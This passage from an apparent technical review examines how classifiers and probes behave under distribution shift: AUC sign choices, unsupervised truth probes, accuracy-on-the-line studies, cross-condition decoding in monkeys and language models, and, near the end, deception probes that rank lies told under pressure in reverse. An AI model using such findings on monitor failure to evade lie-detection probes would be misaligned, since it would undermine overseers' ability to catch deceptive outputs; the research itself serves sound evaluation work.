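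pROC's *Frequently asked questions* confirm that users who resample or randomise their data should expect an average AUC above 0.5 with this setting. The manual page, Debian's *roc.Rd*, tells them to set the direction explicitly in such cases to avoid a bias towards higher values. This matters for the checks in the previous section, since a bootstrap or permutation test can choose a new direction in every repetition. Since version 1.15.0, released in June 2019, pROC has printed a message when it chooses the direction, but users can turn the message off.

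Automatic direction can still give an AUC below 0.5, because the package chooses the direction by comparing the medians of the two groups, not AUCs. Suppose the positives score 1, 5 and 6 and the negatives score 2, 4 and 9. The positives have the higher median, so the package keeps higher scores as the sign of a positive. But the positive scores higher in only four of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.44.

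Other programs keep the direction fixed. IBM's *ROC curve appears under diagonal reference line* includes a question from a user of the statistics program SPSS who kept the default options, under which larger values indicate the positive class, and got an AUC of 0.260. The result puzzled the user, but the fixed direction left the low AUC visible. To check whether an unfamiliar program does the same, one can give it scores that rank every negative above every positive, for which it should return an AUC of 0.

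### Probes that have no sign

For some probes, training does not determine a direction at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a representation of truth without using labels. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "no" version. Training minimises the average of

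[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" has a loss of 0.01, and swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss. The loss is low when a probe separates the two answers consistently, but it doesn't depend on which answer is true.

Burns and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy on each test set both ways and reported the higher value. The average was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and calibrating their answers. Choosing the higher value would raise the average accuracy of random guesses to only about 52% on 400 examples, the size of most of their test sets, so chance alone cannot explain the result. The more serious drawback is that a probe whose direction reversed between two datasets would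 seem to transfer perfectly.

Later studies have continued to use labels for this step. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) calls it "truth-disambiguation" and uses random probes as a lower baseline for the trained ones. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes several methods as unsupervised, but a footnote added after a reader's question explains that labels determined the sign. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, chose the direction with the higher AUC for their fully unsupervised probes. They warn that such methods can fail in practice without anyone noticing, because people would use them where nobody has the correct answers.

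Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used a stricter procedure for most of their tests in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They chose each unsupervised probe's sign using labelled validation examples from its training distribution, then kept that sign on the new distribution, so an inversion on Bob's questions would still show up as an AUC below 0.5. They chose the signs of probes with random weights in the same way, because earlier work had found that some random probes reach a high AUC through this step alone.

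Choosing the right sign helps little if the probe has found the wrong feature. In one test, the correct answers determined the sign of CCS probes trained on all the questions, and these probes recovered 15% of the AUC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts on Bob's hard questions. CCS probes that got both their training data and their sign from Alice's easy questions recovered 54%.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels, which they present as possible in principle. Suppose a probe puts "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Spain" in different groups. If the groups correspond to truth and falsehood, one of these statements is false, so "Lyon is in France and Lyon is in Spain" must be false too. The group that contains the combined statement is then the false one. This requires the probe to work on compound statements, and if the probe detects something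 other than truth, the resulting sign has no clear meaning.

### An inverted classifier in use

An inverted classifier used with a threshold can be worse than no classifier. Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spreads, the AUC is 0.2, and the threshold flags 10% of negatives. The classifier flags only 0.7% of positives. Among 1,000 cases with 100 positives, it would flag 90 negatives and, on average, fewer than one positive, while picking 91 cases at random would find about nine positives. Reviewers would spend their time on false alarms while nearly all the real cases passed as safe. If the two classes have different spreads, some thresholds may still do better than chance.

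Reversing the scores does not fix the threshold. If a new text format raises every score above the threshold, the classifier flags everything, and swapping its decisions makes it flag nothing. The reversed scores may still have an AUC of 0.8, but using them requires a new threshold, and choosing one takes more information about the new data.

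## Does a good score on a near shift predict a good score on a far one?

For many image datasets, a score on familiar or slightly shifted data can stand in for a score on distant data, at least for comparing models. This is useful because labelled examples from a distant distribution are often expensive. The relation tends to break down when a shift makes a shortcut feature misleading, which is also when an AUC can fall below 0.5.

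Most of the evidence comes from studies that train many models on the same data and check whether those that do better on one test set also do better on another. A strong positive correlation means that the models rank in much the same order on both sets, although all of them may do much worse on the second. Most of these studies measure accuracy, not AUC.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary held-out data against its accuracy on a shifted test set, with both axes on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line.

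| Training data | What changed in the shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images, collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New images, collected in a similar way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
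| YCB-Objects, computer-drawn objects | Lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

More training data or longer training moved a model along the line, not off it.

A simple calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ in *d* dimensions, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the means by α and the standard deviation by γ, and also moves the two means a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ of length 1,

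Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ · Δ

Only the last term can move a model off the line. If Δ is unrelated to the weights, θ · Δ is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. All models then lie close to a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 95% falls to about 87%, and 80% falls to about 72%.

This calculation assumes that α is positive and Δ is random, which almost rules out a reversal. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A reversed shortcut has the same effect without an adversary, because the models put weight on the shortcut and the shift moves the classes in the opposite direction along it.

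They also reported exceptions. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate on a new one, and averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the variation. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images lowered R² to 0.44, but R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

The line may appear so often partly because of the choice of test sets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that most still show the line. They argue that these benchmarks lack shifts that make shortcuts harmful, so they cannot show whether a model depends on shortcuts. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shift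 can reveal this dependence if it reverses a shortcut's link with the label or weakens the shortcut's signal enough relative to noise.

### Accuracy on the wrong line

The scatter on Camelyon17 partly concealed a negative correlation. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, producing versions of each with between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the ten-pass versions of all ten networks together, which is closer to how earlier studies had sampled models. They also found negative correlations on four of five other datasets.

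Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied how label noise can produce this pattern. Their argument concerns a linear classifier with a few signal features, which determine the true label, and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. If some training labels are wrong, the signal features cannot explain them. A classifier that fits every training example must therefore memorise the wrong labels by putting weight on nuisance features. Now suppose a shift changes only the nuisance features, adding δᵢ to feature *i*. The score changes by

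Σ wᵢδᵢ

where the sum runs over the nuisance features that the classifier uses. The paper proves that a correctly classified positive is likely to become an error under three conditions: the nuisance weights are not too small, the shift pushes against them on average, and the original score is not far above the threshold. For example, suppose a positive has a score of 3 and the shift lowers each nuisance feature by 0.5. If the classifier gives 20 of these features a weight of 0.1, the score falls to 2. If it gives 100 of them that weight, the score falls to −2 and the example is misclassified.

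More training data can make this worse when some labels are wrong. If the error rate stays the same, a larger dataset helps the classifier learn the signal better, but it also contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features to memorise them. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, adding data raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one. Without label noise, adding data raised both.

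The researchers then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on FMoW-CS, the satellite images with an adjustable link between region and label. At a label noise rate of 0.5, networks that fitted every training label showed a negative correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. The correlation was positive without label noise, and weaker but still positive for networks that did not fully fit the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early. On Colored MNIST, the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with more.

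A negative correlation across models does not mean that any model ranks the classes in reverse. In the linear argument, the shift doesn't depend on the label, so it lowers the scores of both classes alike. This reduces accuracy at a fixed threshold but does not reverse the ranking.

### OODSelect

Models' ordinary and shifted accuracy can be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on many of its examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such examples. On one of the datasets, Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, the researchers trained models on three locations and tested them on 6,122 images from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all the test images, but −0.77 on 1,000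 of them (about 16%) selected by OODSelect. In the paper's examples, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the others resemble the training images, with the animal in the centre in daylight.

The method has four steps:

1. Train many varied models on the same data. For Terra Incognita there were 2,980.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on ordinary held-out images, and record which of the shifted images it classifies correctly.
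3. Give each shifted image a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise corr(ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(*S* − sum of weights)². The second term keeps the number of selected images close to a chosen size *S*.
4. Calculate the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

OODSelect needs images that weaker models get right more often than stronger ones, so picking the hardest images would not give the same result. An image that every model gets wrong does not distinguish better models from worse ones, so it cannot make the correlation negative. The 1,000 most misclassified images in Terra Incognita had a correlation of −0.24, with a standard error of 0.18. Picking the images farthest from the training data in another network's representation space also failed to find the negative correlations.

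The table compares OODSelect with random and hardest subsets of the same size. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, which reduces the influence of outliers.

| Test set | Images selected | OODSelect | Random | Hardest | OODSelect, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 50,000 of 71,433 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.87 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 | 0.89 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
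| Camelyon17, one hospital | 50,000 of 146,722 | −0.66 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| PACS, sketches | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions do not change when they use ranks. This is true of the chest X-rays, where the negative correlation covers 70% of the test set, but the evidence from the other three is weaker. A few models with extreme accuracies probably account for much of the −0.77, although a larger selection of 1,500 Terra Incognita images has a rank correlation of −0.54.

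A search through thousands of images could turn up a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers' main check was to test on held-out models. The correlation persisted there, though it should have disappeared if the search had merely exploited accidents in particular models. For chest X-rays, it also remained negative when the search and the test used different families of architecture, although its strength changed. Subsets of different sizes, selected independently, overlapped more than random ones would.

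These checks show that the pattern extends to new models, but they used the same images as the search, so they don't show whether it extends to new images. To test this, someone would have to describe what the selected images have in common and collect more images that fit the description. The researchers tried to generate such descriptions with language models, but the results were inconsistent.

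It is also uncertain whether shortcuts cause the pattern. A poor model that calls almost every animal a coyote gets all the coyotes right, so a subset with many coyotes could favour poor models. The chest X-rays are some evidence against this kind of explanation, because 39% of patients in the subset had no abnormal finding, compared with 38% overall.

### Averaging over test sets

Averaging AUCs over several test sets can also hide a reversal. A probe with an AUC of 0.8 on one far set and 0.2 on another has a mean of 0.5, the same as a probe that scores 0.5 on both. With 100 positives and 100 negatives in each set, the AUC of random scores has a standard error of 0.041, so 0.8 and 0.2 are each about seven standard errors from chance. The first probe detects something related to the label in both sets, but the relation has opposite signs. Each AUC is correct, and only the averaging hides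 the reversal. This differs from pooling examples from different groups, which involves comparing scores between sets.

The mean also depends on how many near sets a series happens to include. Here are two invented probes:

| Probe | Near set 1 | Near set 2 | Near set 3 | Far set | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Adding another easy near set would put probe A ahead, although it ranks the far set in reverse.

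When David and colleagues left out one dataset of prompts at a time, the accuracy of their probes had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across ordinary cross-validation folds. Accuracy depended more on the test set than on the type of probe. Researchers should therefore report the AUC and its interval for every test set, alongside any average.

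### Which steps to keep, and how to choose a model

A graded series can omit a near set if another one ranks models in almost the same order. For example, Miller and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy almost perfectly predicts scores on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two later collections of similar images (R² of 0.995 and 0.997), so one of them is enough for comparing models. In the series for a truth probe, several mild changes of wording might be redundant in the same way. Sets that break or reverse a suspected shortcut, such as negated statements or true statements that sound unlikely, are worth keeping.

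A classifier that scores well on one shifted dataset is still worth testing on other kinds of shift. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. OPT 30B, trained on the SNLI dataset, was 86.0% accurate on one of these and 49.7% accurate on another, where guessing gives 50%.

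They also checked whether accuracy on different shifted sets rose and fell together during training, beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. At each checkpoint, they predicted the accuracy on every shifted set from ordinary accuracy, subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy, and correlated the differences between sets. The same two sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, so an intermediate test set that seems redundant for one language model may be informative for another. The study covers a single task, with three training runs per model.

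Methods that estimate accuracy on unlabelled data cannot safely replace a missing step either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups involve strong shortcuts. Knowing how much the shift changes a shortcut may help more. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies changes in the link between a data source and the label. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group in familiar data did not reliably predict the same measure on shifted data over five training runs, but the size of the shift predicted it almost linearly.

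Near sets are also risky for choosing between models, because a shortcut that still works there raises the score. In the two-feature example, the classifier that relies on the shortcut beats one that ignores it on training-like data, so choosing by near score selects the classifier whose ranking of examples reverses when the shortcut reverses. Teney and colleagues warn that researchers who keep only the models with the best ordinary accuracy may discard those that would do best on a far shift, and have no way to notice.

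Even a validation set designed to expose shortcuts may not predict test scores. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared the 20 models with the best validation scores on the Follicles dataset. With automatically generated group labels, validation scores had no meaningful relation to test scores, so selecting a model by validation score was little better than picking one at random. It is safer to choose the model on a labelled set in which the shortcut is broken or reversed, and to keep a separate far set for the final score, because selection makes the score on the first set too optimistic.

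## Does a good score on a far shift prove that an abstraction was learned?

A high AUC on a far shift does not prove that a classifier learned the intended concept, because a shortcut feature may work on the far set too. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many shortcuts the researchers have ruled out. To judge this, they need a measurable definition of abstraction, and neuroscience has a widely used one.

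### Cross-condition generalisation

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained two monkeys on a task with eight conditions, four images in each of two contexts. On each trial a monkey saw one image and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The context changed without warning every 50 to 70 trials, and the correct action for every image switched with it. The team recorded 1,378 neurons to find out how three brain areas represented the context.

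An ordinary decoding test trains a linear classifier on some trials from every condition and tests it on other trials from the same conditions. Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the classifier's accuracy on conditions left out of training entirely. The researchers trained a decoder to tell the two contexts apart using three of the four conditions in each context, and tested it on the remaining one from each. They repeated this for all 16 choices of held-out conditions and averaged the accuracies. They call a variable abstract if its CCGP differs significantly from what a random arrangement of the conditions would produce.

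The two tests can give very different results. After the image appeared, ordinary decoding identified the context with about 90% accuracy from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but CCGP was at chance. Ordinary accuracy was also about 90% in the anterior cingulate cortex, in a period that ended just after the image appeared, but CCGP there was about 80%.

The difference is easiest to see with four conditions: a rewarded and an unrewarded image in each of two contexts. Each condition's average neural activity is a point in space. Suppose the points form a square, with context 1 on the left, context 2 on the right, rewarded images at the top and unrewarded ones at the bottom. A decoder trained on the top corners learns that points on the right belong to context 2, and this rule also works on the bottom corners. If the points instead lie at random positions in a high-dimensional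 space, a decoder trained on all four can still separate the contexts, but the direction that separates the rewarded conditions is unrelated to the one that separates the unrewarded conditions.

Even when the conditions form a perfect square, the score depends on which ones the decoder is trained on. A decoder trained on the top-left and bottom-right corners learns a diagonal direction that mixes context with reward, so its AUC on the other two corners is 0.5. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube, three training conditions on each side are enough to avoid this problem.

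Other researchers have adopted the method. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the same 16 splits to a language model's activations. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* averages over 36 splits of objects that vary in colour, shape and width.

### Why the null model matters

A decoder can score perfectly on a random arrangement of points by chance. Suppose it learns from the two rewarded conditions in the four-point example, and trials within each condition hardly vary. Its direction then runs from one training point to the other. The AUC on the unrewarded conditions is 1 if the two classes are in the same order along that direction, and 0 if they are in the opposite order. In a random arrangement, each outcome has a probability of one half. Swapping the training and test conditions gives the same AUC,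 because both results depend on whether the angle between the directions of the rewarded and unrewarded pairs is more or less than 90 degrees.

Shuffling the trial labels does not account for this kind of luck, because all the trials come from just two conditions, and where those two conditions lie is a matter of chance. With 500 test trials from each condition, shuffled labels give an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of cases, so an AUC of 1 would look overwhelmingly significant even if it were due to luck.

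Bernardi and colleagues therefore built a geometric null model. They moved the centre of each condition's cloud of trials to a random position, kept the total variance between conditions the same, and rotated each cloud at random. They repeated this many times to find the range of CCGPs to expect without abstraction. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports CCGPs of 0.73 and 0.32 for decoders of screen position and compares them with shuffled labels. That test cannot rule out that a chance arrangement of the clouds produced these scores.

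For probes too, a single far set is one condition, however many examples it contains, so a narrow confidence interval around a probe's AUC on that set does not show that it would succeed on another far set.

### The argument from a far shift

The argument that a good far score shows abstraction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The concept is the only thing that predicts the label in the same way in the training data and the far set.
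2. The classifier ranks the far set well.
3. Therefore, the classifier uses the concept.

Researchers can measure how well the classifier ranks the far set. It is much harder to show that the two datasets share only the concept, because that requires ruling out every other shared feature, including those nobody has thought of. For example, a simple shortcut also worked well on many of the far test sets that Clymer and colleagues built.

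A good score on a far shift does not prove that the classifier learned the abstraction, because the far set can differ from the training data in many ways and still share the shortcut that the classifier uses. Shared shortcuts are especially likely if both datasets were written by the same people or from the same template. Some shortcuts are hard to separate from the concept in any natural data. For example, educated people believe most of the true statements in textbooks, encyclopedias and news reports, so a probe for common belief could pass as a truth probe on all three. Only deliberately chosen cases, as in a crossed design, can separate truth from common belief.

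### False invariance in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists call a similar test cross-classification. They train a decoder to identify a property from brain activity in one context, then test it in another. If its accuracy is above chance, they often conclude that the brain represents the property the same way in both. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (Soto and Narasiwodeyar, 2023) checked this reasoning in the primary visual cortex, where earlier research had shown that the coding of an object's position depends on the orientation of its edges, and vice versa.

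Five participants lay in a scanner while striped patterns appeared in one of four positions, with the stripes at one of four angles. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish two positions at a single angle, then tested it at all four. Repeating this for each participant and training angle gave 20 analyses. Cross-classification to the other angles was well above chance in all 20, wrongly suggesting that the coding of position does not depend on angle. When they decoded angle and varied position, the decoder worked at its training position in eight of ten analyses, and two of those eight wrongly suggested that the coding of angle does not depend on position.

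This is probably because a scanner measures voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons in a voxel respond to a pattern at the top right when its stripes are horizontal, and an entirely separate 100 respond when they are vertical. The voxel's total activity is the same in both cases. Pooling can therefore make different codes look alike, although identical codes still look identical after pooling.

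One could object that some transfer is real because a minority of neurons in this area do ignore orientation. Soto and Narasiwodeyar therefore simulated two contexts with unrelated neural codes. Cross-classification still gave false positives more often than the nominal 5% at every noise level where decoding worked at all. However, they had chosen how neurons contribute to voxels so that the two contexts would look similar. The simulation shows that false invariance can occur without any shared code, but not how often it does.

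Their remedy is to add a test that looks for evidence against invariance, and to interpret the two results together.

| | No evidence against invariance | Evidence against invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-classification above chance | The code probably tolerates the change of context | Inconclusive |
| Cross-classification at chance | Inconclusive | The code probably depends on context |

One such test checks whether accuracy drops in the new context. For position, it detected no drop in any participant because accuracy was close to its maximum everywhere. A more sensitive test, which compares the whole distribution of the decoder's scores between contexts, detected differences in 17 of the 20 analyses. The combined result for position was therefore "inconclusive" in most cases. A result of "no evidence against invariance" is also informative only if there is enough data. In the simulation,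 the accuracy test detected the difference about 80% of the time at the lowest noise levels and less often at higher ones.

Probes on language models take individual activations as input, so they avoid the scanner's pooling, although averaging activations over many words might have a similar effect. The advice to compare score distributions also applies to probes, because AUC stays the same if a new format raises every score equally. Equal AUCs on near and far sets therefore do not show that the model represents the concept identically in both.

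### Nineteen correct answers out of 32

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) gives an example in which simple text baselines expose a shared shortcut. Shi trained probes to tell whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences. Most of the questions followed templates. For example, consequence questions typically began "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved", while rule questions cited a social rule. Shi then wrote 32 new questions without the templates and compared a probe on the language model Qwen2.5-7B with three methods that use only the text.

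| Method | Accuracy on template questions | Accuracy on rewritten questions | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using single words | 1.000 | 0.500 | 16 |
| Classifier using word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 | 14 |
| Hand-written list of keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 | 24 |
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 | 19 |

The perfect scores on template questions are not evidence of moral reasoning, since counting words also produces perfect scores. On the rewritten questions, both word-counting classifiers dropped to about chance, while the probe stayed slightly above it. Shi concludes that the probe contains information beyond the wording of the templates.

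That conclusion rests on only 32 questions. The probe got 19 right, an accuracy of 0.594. Random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time, and the 95% interval for the probe's accuracy runs from 0.42 to 0.74. The probe's lead over the stronger word-counting classifier, which uses single words, is 0.094, or three questions. Shi gives this lead as 0.156, which is actually the lead over the weaker one. If the probe's true accuracy is 0.594, a test would need about 220 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

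The keyword list did better than the probe. It got 24 answers right, and guessing would do that well only about 0.4% of the time. So even the rewritten questions contain words that reveal the framing, and a probe could do well by detecting those words.

Shi also held out each of the four question sources in turn. Accuracy was 0.90 or higher on three of them. On the fourth, where rule and consequence questions start with the same words and differ only at the end, it was 0.517, close to chance. The probe therefore succeeded only where familiar templates clearly separated the two kinds of question. Shi claims only that the model is sensitive to the style of a question, and leaves open whether it has internalised a way of reasoning.

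### Stronger evidence from grammar

Probes for grammatical sentences provide better evidence of a learned abstraction, because two studies have tested many of the alternative explanations. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) created training errors by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring words in copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books. They then tested the probes on errors collected or designed by linguists, such as "The cats licked itself", and on sentences in six other languages. The test errors rarely look like random damage, so few surface clues should carry over from training.

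The main rival explanation is that the probe detects how probable a sentence is, since ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. The researchers therefore used the language model's sentence probabilities as a baseline. The table gives 95% intervals for the AUCs of the largest model they tested, Gemma-2-9B.

| Test set | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| English, BLiMP | 0.79 to 0.79 | 0.58 to 0.58 |
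| English, CoLA | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.65 |
| English, SyntaxGym | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.49 to 0.54 |
| Swedish | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Dutch | 0.73 to 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Russian | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.48 |
| Japanese | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.67 to 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.58 |

The probe scores higher on all nine sets. A negative control used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility. Here the probes did worse than sentence probability, as expected if they mainly detect grammar. Transfer is weaker in smaller models. With Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the probe and the baseline both have an AUC of 0.57 on Japanese.

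*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, whose test with implausible sentences came up earlier, covers 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained probes on each of 40 kinds of grammatical contrast and tested them on all 40. They counted a transfer as successful if accuracy was significantly higher than for probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out transfers within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered it by only about two points on average. They added several controls:

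- They applied probes to the word just before a sentence goes wrong, where the two versions may already differ but neither contains an error yet. These probes found no signal.
- They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected probability would then tend to rank ordinary test sentences in reverse, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
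- They removed from each probe's direction whatever it shared with directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties. This hardly changed the results, whereas removing the average direction of other grammar probes left the probes unable to distinguish grammatical sentences.

These controls don't prove that the datasets share only grammaticality, but any remaining shortcut would have to work across many kinds of error and go undetected by all three tests. The signal is also far from complete, as successful probes in the five strongest models averaged about 67% accuracy on English. Some of the signal seems to reflect general acceptability, since about 11% of transfers between grammar and properties such as plausibility succeeded, compared with 56% of transfers between kinds of grammatical contrast.

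### Reading out a concept and using it

A probe can find a concept in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Bernardi and colleagues showed this by training a small neural network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Linear decoders could read out all of them from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%, although the network's task involved only two. When measured by CCGP, only those two groupings stood out from the geometric null model.

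CCGP still measures what an outside decoder can do. To connect it with behaviour, Bernardi and colleagues compared the monkeys' correct and incorrect trials. CCGP for context was lower on incorrect trials in all three brain areas, by 0.065 to 0.107. Ordinary decoding also fell, by 0.053 to 0.069, but with much wider uncertainty, and the difference was not significant. The contrast between the two measures is therefore weaker than the difference in significance suggests. A correlation with mistakes also doesn't show that the representation caused them.

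Researchers can test this more directly by adding a probe's direction to a model's activations to see whether its answers change, or by removing the direction to see whether the model needs it. In Shi's tests, adding the direction for moral framing shifted Qwen's log odds of judging an action "acceptable" by an average of 1.7, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two random directions of the same length. Removing the direction had almost no selective effect, perhaps because the model stores the same information elsewhere or doesn't normally need it. On neutral prompts, the activations' position along the direction had no measurable relation to the model's style of reasoning (*r* = −0.06). The grammar studies did not include such interventions, so it is unknown whether the models use the grammaticality direction when they choose words.

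## Does failure or reversal on a far shift disprove it?

A low score on a far shift does not prove that a model lacks an abstraction, because the score describes one classifier and not everything the model represents. People often take such a score to refute three separate claims:

- Transfer: this classifier ranks the new data correctly.
- Representation: the model's activations contain a general representation of the concept, so some decision rule would work across conditions.
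- Use: the model relies on that representation when it produces its output.

An AUC reliably below 0.5 directly refutes only the transfer claim, and only for that kind of data. Training finds one direction among many, and a better one may exist. In the earlier two-feature example, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.171 on data where the concept feature alone would have given 0.760. Testing the use claim requires a different kind of experiment, such as Shi's tests of adding and removing a direction.

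The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use by the model in deciding what to output. If a probe fails in a new domain, that is evidence that the direction it found is not uniform, but another probe on the same model might find a direction that is.

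### One model, opposite results

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements also worked well on the negated ones.

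The team explains the change with two directions in the activations. Along a "polarity" direction, true affirmative statements and false negated statements both score high. Along a general direction, true statements score high with or without "not". At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Someone who tested only layer 7 would have seen an almost complete reversal in a model that represents the truth of negated statements a few layers later. Changing the layer does not always help, though, since it did not fix Kumar's deception probes.

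The prompt also affects how well probes transfer. Probes trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to statements about cities. When a question like "Is the following correct?" came before each equation and statement, the mean AUC on the city statements was 0.96.

Interpreting a probe's failure on a harder task requires a reference probe trained on that task. A probe trained on statements about which of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe did not use. For equations with three operations, even the reference probe had an AUC of only 0.59 under one of the prompts. This is better evidence that the model had no usable representation of the answer, but it is not conclusive.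 Poulis and colleagues had only 700 training equations, with 4,096 activations for each, and tested only linear probes at the last token.

Changing the training prompts can also raise a deception probe's AUC from below 0.5 to above it. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using Apollo Research's recipe, in which the same factual statements follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The standard instructions gave an AUC of 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure, and instructions that described dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. The second figure is somewhat optimistic because the team tried 23 pairs of instructions and reported the best one for each test set.

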